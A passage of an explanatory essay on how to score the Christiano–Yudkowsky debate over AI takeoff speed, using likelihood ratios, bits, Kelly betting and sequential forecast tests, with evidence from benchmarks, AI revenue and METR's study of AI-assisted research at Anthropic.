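The evidence builds up slowly. If Christiano's 25% and the hypothetical 5% are spread evenly over twenty years, Yudkowsky gains less than 0.1 bits from five years without the event. Even a final "no" would be weak evidence about takeoff, because the growth would also fail to appear if powerful AI arrived after 2045. Christiano put only a 25% chance on transformative AI by 2040, so much of his loss on this bet would reflect his timelines.

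### Does revenue count?

In 2023, a defender of the slow view argued on LessWrong that smaller sums of money already provided evidence. On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they will earn less than that, perhaps anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six tenfold steps. If each step is equally likely to be the last one before takeoff, the fast view implies a one-third chance of takeoff before AI revenue reaches $1 billion a year. Reaching that revenue without a takeoff therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the slow view by 3/2.

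A commenter who expected a fast takeoff objected that this was not his prediction. He wrote that he couldn't work out from his belief in fast takeoff how much money today's AI would make, just as one can't work out the half-life of tritium from the law of conservation of energy. Nobody doubts the law for that reason, he added. He also thought it had always been obvious that AI could earn a billion dollars, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year.

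The defender replied that a claim about takeoff speed must imply something about what AI does beforehand. If ordinary AI systems transform the world first, the takeoff was slow. The fast view must therefore become less probable at some point on the way to $10 trillion, though nearly all of the drop might come at the last step.

This choice matters more than the revenue figures. The table compares the even spread with one that puts 90% of the fast view's probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and spreads the other 10% evenly below $1 trillion. Both columns assume that each level is certain under the slow view.

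| Yearly revenue reached | Factor for the slow view, even spread | Factor for the slow view, 90% on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 1.09 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 1.11 |

The commenter seems right about the early billions, which hardly anyone would have ruled out. But someone who prefers the right-hand column should be able to explain why AI might easily earn $1 trillion a year without a takeoff but not $10 trillion. Otherwise, they seem to have chosen the last step as the point where they could be proved wrong because it was convenient.

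The defender also accepted that this kind of evidence can only count against the fast view. He compared it to a disagreement between Alice, who thinks the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob, who thinks it will end at a random moment before then. Each day the world survives makes Bob's view less likely, and only the end of the world could prove him right.

### Has takeoff begun?

In 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether anything that had happened so far was evidence in the takeoff debate. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that AI had taken longer than he expected to get from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein.

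This looks like a point for Christiano. He had said in 2021 that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks, whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply a quick passage. He hadn't seen how to turn this into a bet, so neither man gave a probability. If, for illustration, a slow passage had a 60% chance on Christiano's view and 20% on Yudkowsky's, Christiano would gain 1.6 bits. Yudkowsky added that his admission did not concern the vast range of ability above Einstein's, and the takeoff dispute is largely about how fast AI will cross that range.

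One commenter thought there had been no test. By Christiano's definition, takeoff involves doublings of world output, and AI had not yet had a discernible effect on output. In the commenter's view, takeoff hadn't started, so nobody could have observed whether it was slow.

Another replied that takeoff had begun, but under conditions that people hadn't foreseen. People had thought of takeoff as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Instead, AI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive while its abilities were still very uneven, better than most people's in some areas but not human-level overall.

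The first commenter answered that Christiano's argument was about society. Christiano had expected the economy to grow by perhaps 50% a year before it grew by 100%, and the world of 2025 was clearly not like that. So anyone who believed that takeoff had begun, or that superintelligence was a few years away, was describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The commenter believed neither claim.

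To avoid that verdict, world output would have to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. If output grew by 3% in each of the past two years and the one-year doubling begins two years from now, output would have to grow by about 37% a year in the meantime.

### Faster progress since 2024

The clearest change in the measurements came in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, though it describes scores from before 2023 as very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI finds that since these models appeared in September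 2024, the best score has risen linearly at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed a speedup, and two separate straight lines fitted those three best.

Neither camp had given a probability for this, and Yudkowsky had doubted that such a graph could mean much. When Christiano asked in 2021 whether you could measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what you would put on the vertical axis. He had only a rough feeling that progress had been faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computation needed for a fixed task was falling, or how much results improved for a fixed amount of money.

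Which view gains Bayes points depends on how the event is described. The slope of the line nearly doubled, which favors the fast view, since Christiano had said that he expected measurable trends to break less often than Yudkowsky did. But the scores did not leap, as they might if new abilities appeared suddenly. Suppose a slope change this large had a 15% chance on the slow view and 20% on the fast view, and the absence of a leap had a 90% chance on the slow view and 75% on the fast view. If the two facts are independent, together they favor the fast view by a factor of 1.11, or 0.15 bits. Slightly different guesses would reverse the result.

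The two straight lines count a little against another part of Christiano's story, in which growth accelerates continuously and would produce a curve that bends upward. But he was describing the whole economy over a long period, and a few years of benchmark scores are a poor test of that.

### Investment and adoption

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a clear disagreement on AI spending and revenue. In 2021, Christiano estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to grow into the trillions before the end, and AI revenue probably to reach the trillions too. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI infrastructure in 2026.

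AI investment so far is evidence for Christiano, but it is unclear how strong. Investment has not reached the level that Yudkowsky called prohibited, and he gave no probability for a level in between. Later in the same conversation, he also allowed that the world might spend a trillion dollars on AI and still be destroyed by an unusual prototype that most of the money did not fund. Once spending reaches the trillions, he loses heavily if you score his first remark, but much less if you score the second.

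The slow adoption of AI so far favors neither side. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that fewer than 10% of companies were using AI agents in most business functions. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to hold back useful AI, and Christiano also thought the AI of the time was slow to deploy. Christiano expected stronger systems to spread faster, so slow adoption would count against him only if it continued as AI became much more capable.

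### AI research at Anthropic

The 2026 evidence most directly relevant to takeoff concerns AI that helps build AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. Globaia gives the share of the work that Claude led, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad request and a person approved the result.

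| Month of 2026 | March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share led by Claude | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

No part of the work was fully automated. Anthropic had Claude rate the tasks and compared its ratings with those of staff. They matched exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time. The steep rise may exaggerate the change, because a task counts only when it crosses from "collaborates" to "leads", and steady improvement could push many tasks across that line within a few months.

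AI doing a larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the project goes only twice as fast. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. METR thought that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also criticized the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

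From August to October 2026, METR then studied Anthropic from the inside, and it published the results on November 5. According to Globaia's summary, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause.

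These figures are far from certain. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times as fast when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than usual.

Christiano predicted something very similar in 2021. He expected AI to automate AI research gradually, and at some point to make people and AI together twice as good at further progress. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would fail if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he meant the field's overall output, bottlenecks included, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers always held it back. METR's estimate falls short of his milestone because it covers one company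 and a limited kind of task, but it is in the direction he predicted.

Yudkowsky's view also allows for partial automation of AI research. He said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world, but he didn't want to sound very definite about that. He would not have been surprised by a powerful prototype whose predecessors had never automated much research. Yet one of his sketches of a fast takeoff begins with an AI that DeepMind uses to help build smaller AIs. If, for illustration, partial automation on this scale had a 70% chance on the slow view and a 40% chance on the fast view, observing it would favor the slow view by 0.8 bits.

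That award doesn't account for the state of the economy. Research at Anthropic has sped up while the economy still looks fairly ordinary, as you would expect on the fast view. Suppose that, given the automation, an ordinary economy had a 30% chance on the slow view and 60% on the fast view. The chance of both together is then 21% on the slow view and 24% on the fast view, so the evidence as a whole slightly favors the fast view. It supports Christiano's account of how AI research speeds up, but makes it less likely that the economy will change as early as he predicted.

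The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Globaia reports that three months earlier, even the most bullish of the project's forecasters had given less than a 4% chance to a pace this high. A rival who had said 20% would have gained at least 2.3 bits over any of them. But neither takeoff camp gave a figure, and the forecasters were predicting when AI would speed up, not whether the economy would change first.

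The project's six authors now all expect that at some point in 2027 an AI will be able to outperform the best human AI researchers. Others doubt that METR's data can support this. Writers at Scheme point out that the data are consistent with both a one-time jump and a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. In the AI Futures Project's model, a one-time jump would produce roughly two years of progress in 2027, measured at the old rate, and a loop would produce four or five. A loop would not settle the takeoff dispute, since both men expect one eventually. They disagree about how suddenly it will speed up and how much the economy will have changed by then.

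### Observations that would separate the views

Some events would have likelihood ratios far from one. The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates either man has given. Each is the chance that the event happens before the first one-year doubling of world output.

| Event | Slow view | Fast view | Award if it happens | Award if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes 10% growth in world output in a single year | 80% | 15% | 2.4 bits to slow | 2.1 bits to fast |
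| The pace of research at a leading company goes from 2 times the old rate to 10 times within three months | 5% | 30% | 2.6 bits to fast | 0.4 bits to slow |
| The decisive AI comes from an approach on which rivals had spent little | 10% | 40% | 2 bits to fast | 0.6 bits to slow |
| A project that cost $1 billion soon earns $100 billion a year | 3% | 8% | 1.4 bits to fast | 0.1 bits to slow |

The two men's statements support the growth row best. Christiano thought such a year was very likely before the end. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, but said that if AI clearly caused it, he would feel fairly good about agreeing that Christiano's prophecy had begun to come true.

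The third row covers the disagreement about neglected research that came up over EfficientZero. Yudkowsky complained that slow takeoff requires a world without secrets, where nobody can spend $1 billion on the research that leads to powerful AI before someone else has spent $100 million. People might not agree on which approach was decisive until it was too late to use the answer.

Christiano called the event in the last row crazy, but it would be weaker evidence than it sounds because Yudkowsky doesn't expect it either. He thinks regulators would get in the way of a product making that much money out of nowhere. Christiano also said that his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

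A sudden rise in the pace of research could have little to do with either view. Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, to use it to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. A long pause followed by a restart might therefore look like the second row without supporting Yudkowsky's idea of a threshold. To use that row as evidence, forecasters would have to agree beforehand on how to treat a pause.

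They would also need better measurements. METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, is precise enough to reveal a rise to 10 times but not a rise from 2 times to 3, which is the kind of gradual change that Christiano expects.

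## Adding up several awards

Few single events could settle the takeoff dispute, so anyone keeping score has to combine awards from many events. They can multiply the likelihood ratios or add the bits, but the total can be badly wrong if the events are connected or if someone picked them because of how they turned out.

### Events with a common cause

The probability of two events on one view is

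P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H)

The last term is the probability of the second event under that view, given that the first has happened. You can therefore multiply ratios only if each later probability is conditional on the earlier events.

Suppose AI makes a big gain on each of three benchmarks, and one view gave each gain a 60% chance while its rival gave each 30%. Each gain then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the gains are independent on each view, so that learning of one would not change either side's forecast of the next, the three together have a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. But suppose instead that all three gains happen if scaling (training larger models on more data) keeps working, and none happen if it doesn't. After the first gain, both sides should be certain of the other two, so those each have a ratio of 1 and the three together have a ratio of only 2.

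Most real cases fall in between. Suppose each gain has a 90% chance if scaling works and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and scaling has a 60% chance of working on one view and 30% on the other. A single gain then has a ratio of 1.7. Cubing that for three gains gives about 5, but the correct combined ratio is 2.0. Gains on a hundred more benchmarks couldn't raise it above 2, because they would only confirm that scaling works, which is twice as likely on one view as on the other.

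The Olympiad golds of July 2025 are a real example. Google announced its gold two days after OpenAI. Anyone who knew of OpenAI's result would have given another company a good chance of matching it, whatever they thought about takeoff, so the second gold should get almost no award of its own.

The domain experts' lead over the superforecasters on four AI questions is harder to judge. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but all four questions were, in effect, about whether AI would improve quickly. If any AI able to win Olympiad gold was bound to reach the other three scores too, the ratio for the whole set is the same as for gold alone, about 3.7. The forecasters gave a probability for each question but none for the combination, so the actual combined ratio can't be calculated.

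Connected events can also be worth more than the separate awards suggest. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought GPT-3's knowledge of language ought to be enough for very good machine translation, if somebody knew how to get at it. Someone who thinks this way may expect abilities to arrive together. Suppose a jump in translation and a jump in programming each have a 10% chance on both views, so neither jump alone favors either view. If a jump in translation raises the chance of a jump in programming to 50% on the fast view but leaves it at 10% on the slow view, the probability of both jumps is 5% on the fast view and 1% on the slow view. Together, the jumps favor the fast view by 5 to 1.

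The score for Christiano's proposed batch of five "crazy" events also depends on whether the events are independent. If none of them happens, he would be ahead by a factor of 2.4 assuming independence, but by only 1.19 if a single cause would produce all five or none. The simplest safeguard is for both sides to restate their probabilities before each event, after seeing all the earlier results. The ratios then multiply correctly however the events are connected.

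### Who picks the events

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, an Atari-playing program, Christiano said you have to weigh such a jump in performance against all the cases where people "don't crush previous benchmark results" and make only modest progress. Those cases rarely appear on anyone's list of evidence.

Imagine researchers work on 20 unrelated benchmarks in a year. The fast view gives each one a 20% chance of a jump, and the slow view gives it 10%. Two jump and 18 don't.

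| Results on the list | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The two jumps | 4 for the fast view |
| The 18 quiet results | 8.3 for the slow view |
| All 20 | 2.1 for the slow view |

Someone could fill a list with true results, score each one correctly, and still choose the winner.

If you know how someone chose the items on a list, you can partly correct for the selection. Suppose a friend who believes in fast takeoff always reports two jumps if she can find them. Her report then tells you only that at least two of the 20 benchmarks jumped. The chance of that is 93% on the fast view and 61% on the slow view, so her report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, not 4.

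Past events are especially prone to this problem. Yudkowsky suggested arguing more about history because it is concrete and both men could check the details. Christiano was willing, but he was "more scared of letting you pick arbitrary things to 'predict'", since differences in how well each of them knew a subject would matter more. Yudkowsky soon brought up the software industry from 1980 to 2000, when small teams beat big corporations, and said he couldn't make Christiano's view fit it. He added that such victories had since become much rarer, mainly because of regulation, in his view. A scorer who looks at the 1980s and one who looks at the 2010s may therefore disagree about whether large, well-funded groups usually win.

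The best remedy is to agree on a list of questions before anyone knows the answers, let each side nominate half, and score every question, including the dull ones. Christiano was happy to let Yudkowsky choose the topic for a bet about the future, which is much safer than letting him choose among known results. It still has a risk, because people can nominate subjects they have studied, and Christiano admitted he would often lose to a specialist. Letting each side nominate half balances this advantage but doesn't remove it. A side could also nominate ten versions of the same benchmark, so the two sides should group questions that share a cause and give a probability for each combination of answers.

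Yudkowsky once posted a link that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Such fair-mindedness helps, but it can't replace a list of results. Even two people who both report evidence against their own views will mostly notice striking events and miss many of the quiet results that should count the other way.

### "Not in the next few years"

Yudkowsky's complaint that AI skeptics keep ruling out an achievement until it has almost arrived also involves quiet results. The skeptics are usually right for a while, because an achievement can arrive in only one year and they are right in each year before it.

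Suppose a skeptic gives the achievement a 2% chance each year and a rival gives it 10%. Each quiet year multiplies the skeptic's odds by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and five of them put him ahead by about 1.5 to 1. If the achievement arrives in the sixth year, the rival gains a factor of 5 and ends up ahead by

(0.10 / 0.02) / (0.98 / 0.90)^5 ≈ 3.3

The skeptic was right in five of the six years but still lost by 1.7 bits. To tie, he would have needed 19 quiet years before the achievement.

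That supports Yudkowsky, but people remember skeptics mainly for the achievements that did arrive. Suppose the skeptic and the rival made the same forecasts about ten unrelated achievements, and only one arrived in the six years. The skeptic then has 59 quiet results and one miss, and leads by about 30 to 1. You can't tell whether skeptics are overconfident without also counting the things they correctly said would not happen.

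Forecasts that cover several years create another trap because they overlap. Suppose the skeptic says every January that the achievement won't come within five years. At 2% a year, he gives it a 9.6% chance in each five-year period, while his rival gives it 41%. If it arrives in year six, the skeptic's forecasts from the start of years two through six are all wrong. Scoring every forecast separately puts the rival ahead by about 900 to 1 instead of 3.3 to 1, because it counts one event five times.

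You can avoid this by scoring only the coming year of each forecast. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) handles a similar problem by splitting the forecasts into separate series. If people forecast three days ahead, for example, one series contains the forecasts from days 1, 4, 7 and so on. The resulting tests are harder to construct and less powerful than the paper's tests for forecasts one step ahead.

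A skeptic can also do better by updating his probability in time. Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether he expected to know, more than four years ahead, that an AI might win the Olympiad challenge within four years. Christiano answered that his pessimism had no fixed horizon. He would become less confident as AI got closer to the goal, or perhaps much more confident if spending rose a thousandfold and AI still wasn't close. If the skeptic in the example had noticed progress and raised his probability to 8% for the sixth year, he would have lost only a factor of 1.25 and stayed slightly ahead.

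### Weights and wealth

You can keep a running tally as the weights in a mixture of experts, which is a weighted average of people's forecasts. Christiano had such a mixture in mind for the Olympiad bet. After each outcome, you multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave that outcome, then rescale the weights so they add up to 1.

| | Skeptic's weight | Rival's weight | Your forecast for the next year |
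|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| After five quiet years | 60% | 40% | 5.2% |
| After the event in year six | 23% | 77% | 8.1% for a similar event |

Kelly betting produces the same numbers in money. A Kelly bettor stakes the share of her wealth that maximizes its expected logarithm. Staking everything on each favorable bet would maximize her expected profit, but a single loss would ruin her. Suppose the market price of an event implies a probability of m, and she believes the probability is p. If p is higher than m, she stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on the event. If p is lower, she stakes (m − p)/m of her wealth against it.

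The commenter who turned the Olympiad bet into play money suggested weighting two people by their total earnings on Manifold. If Yudkowsky and Christiano start with equal wealth and both follow the Kelly rule, their bets match only at a price of 12%, the average of their forecasts, not at the 10% implied by the commenter's odds of 9 to 1. Christiano stakes 0.04/0.12, or a third of his wealth, and Yudkowsky stakes 0.04/0.88, or about 4.5%. Whether or not an AI wins gold, the ratio of their wealth afterward equals the award calculated from their forecasts of 16% and 8%, so they wouldn't have to agree separately on a number of Bayes points.

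Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove this for any number of bettors. The market price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and each outcome redistributes the wealth according to Bayes' theorem. The paper also proves that if a bettor starts with a share w of the total wealth, the market's total log score never falls more than log2(1/w) bits behind hers. An onlooker who gives Yudkowsky and Christiano equal weight at the start, updates the weights in the same way, and always uses the weighted forecast will therefore finish at most one bit behind the better of the two, even after a thousand questions. This doesn't guarantee a good score, since the better of the two might still be a poor forecaster.

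Cautious gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full amount after moving your belief part of the way to the market price. If Yudkowsky and Christiano each staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, they would bet as if their forecasts were 13% and 11%, and gold would put Yudkowsky ahead by a factor of only 1.18. He would get the same award if only a quarter of the gap between their forecasts came from their worldviews. One drawback of staking less is that, in a simulated market of 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept swinging with recent outcomes, as if older outcomes gradually counted for less.

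Actual play-money totals are less reliable as weights. Traders don't all follow the Kelly rule, and some avoid questions that take years to answer. One person who bet the Olympiad market down from 58% to 40% thought the price was a bargain, but complained that the bet would tie up the money for a long time. A trader's total may therefore reflect a preference for questions that resolve quickly as much as an understanding of AI.

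### Forecasts that change before the answer

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the idea to people who keep revising a forecast of the same event. In its example, Bob and Alice forecast whether the home team will win a basketball game, and the home team wins.

| Start of quarter | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |

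Alice and Bob gave the same four numbers in different orders, so their average log scores are equal. But suppose each starts with $50 and they place new Kelly bets with each other every quarter. Bob first bets on the home team at a price of 65%. When his estimate drops to 50%, the price drops too, and his position is worth only $45. In the third quarter he bets against the home team, just before he moves to Alice's estimate of 80%. He finishes with about $41 and Alice with about $59, because his estimates always lagged hers.

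These amounts don't depend on who won the game. Once Bob and Alice agree on a probability, their new bets cancel the old ones. This could be useful in a debate about takeoff, since people could collect awards years before anyone knows the answer. But it rewards whoever first reaches the probability they later agree on, and they might both be wrong.

Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game, pairing a correct model with an incorrect one in 110 combinations. After one game, betting was the best way to identify the correct model in 50 combinations, and averaging the log or Brier scores was best in 46. (The Brier score is based on the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome.) After five games, with winnings carried over from one game to the next, betting was best in 98. The takeoff camps would likewise need to bet on a series of questions to benefit much from the method. Unlike in the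 simulation, there is also no guarantee that either side is correct.

### Skill or luck

All these tallies take the approach that the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984 called prequential. You judge forecasters only on the forecasts they made and the outcomes that occurred, not on how they reached their numbers or what they would have said if events had gone differently. This lets you score Yudkowsky's intuition against Christiano's trend lines. But it also means someone can earn a good score by learning quickly from events, even if the worldview he started with was wrong.

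A lead can also come from luck. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if your rival's probabilities are exactly right, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that your running ratio against him will ever reach 20 to 1, however long you keep score. This follows from Turing's observation that the likelihood ratio in favor of a false hypothesis averages 1.

Choe and Ramdas test which of two forecasters has the better average score without assuming that either is correct. This suits a debate about AI, where probably neither side's probabilities are exactly right. Their method gives a range for the true difference in average scores. With 95% probability, the range contains the true difference at every moment, not just at one chosen in advance. This matters because people tend to announce totals right after a striking event. In a simulation, an ordinary 95% interval missed the true difference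 at some point much more than 5% of the time.

The test can need a lot of data. Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were slightly better, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. The takeoff camps may disagree more than two baseball forecasters do, and would then need fewer questions. But the earlier estimate of about 42 questions for forecasts of 12% and 4% assumed that one of the two was exactly right, and a test without that assumption will usually take longer.

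A lead can also be temporary. When Choe and Ramdas compared methods of forecasting rain in Brussels, one method had a clear lead over another by 2012, lost it later that year, and regained it only in 2016, so someone who stopped in 2014 would have found no clear winner.

### An award nobody collects

A camp can earn the better average score by predicting slightly better in every ordinary year, even if it is wrong about the one year that matters most. If that year brings a catastrophe, nobody will be left to correct the total. Yudkowsky once tentatively guessed that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. A commenter suggested betting that AI would not have killed everyone by a month after the first fully self-driving car went on the road. Yudkowsky could never collect on such a bet, because he would win only if everyone were dead.

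Suppose a pessimist gives catastrophe a 5% chance each year and an optimist gives it 1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the optimist is ahead by about 1.5 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the pessimist by a factor of 5, but nobody could record it. If 5% is exactly right, the pessimist should gain about 0.06 bits a year on the optimist, averaged over all outcomes, but he loses about 0.06 bits in every year that people survive to score. When only those years are scored, the log score no longer rewards honesty, because a forecaster would get the best record by putting the chance of catastrophe at zero.

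The quiet years are weak evidence for the optimist, though his unbroken record makes them look stronger. The pessimist's best hope of earning points is to forecast earlier events that people will survive, or to bet as Bob and Alice did. Suppose the two start with equal wealth, and the pessimist gives catastrophe by 2045 a 50% chance while the optimist gives it 10%. If warning signs bring the optimist up to 50%, the pessimist will have about 1.5 times the optimist's wealth while everyone is still alive. That requires warning signs the optimist would accept, and there may not be any in the most sudden versions of fast takeoff.
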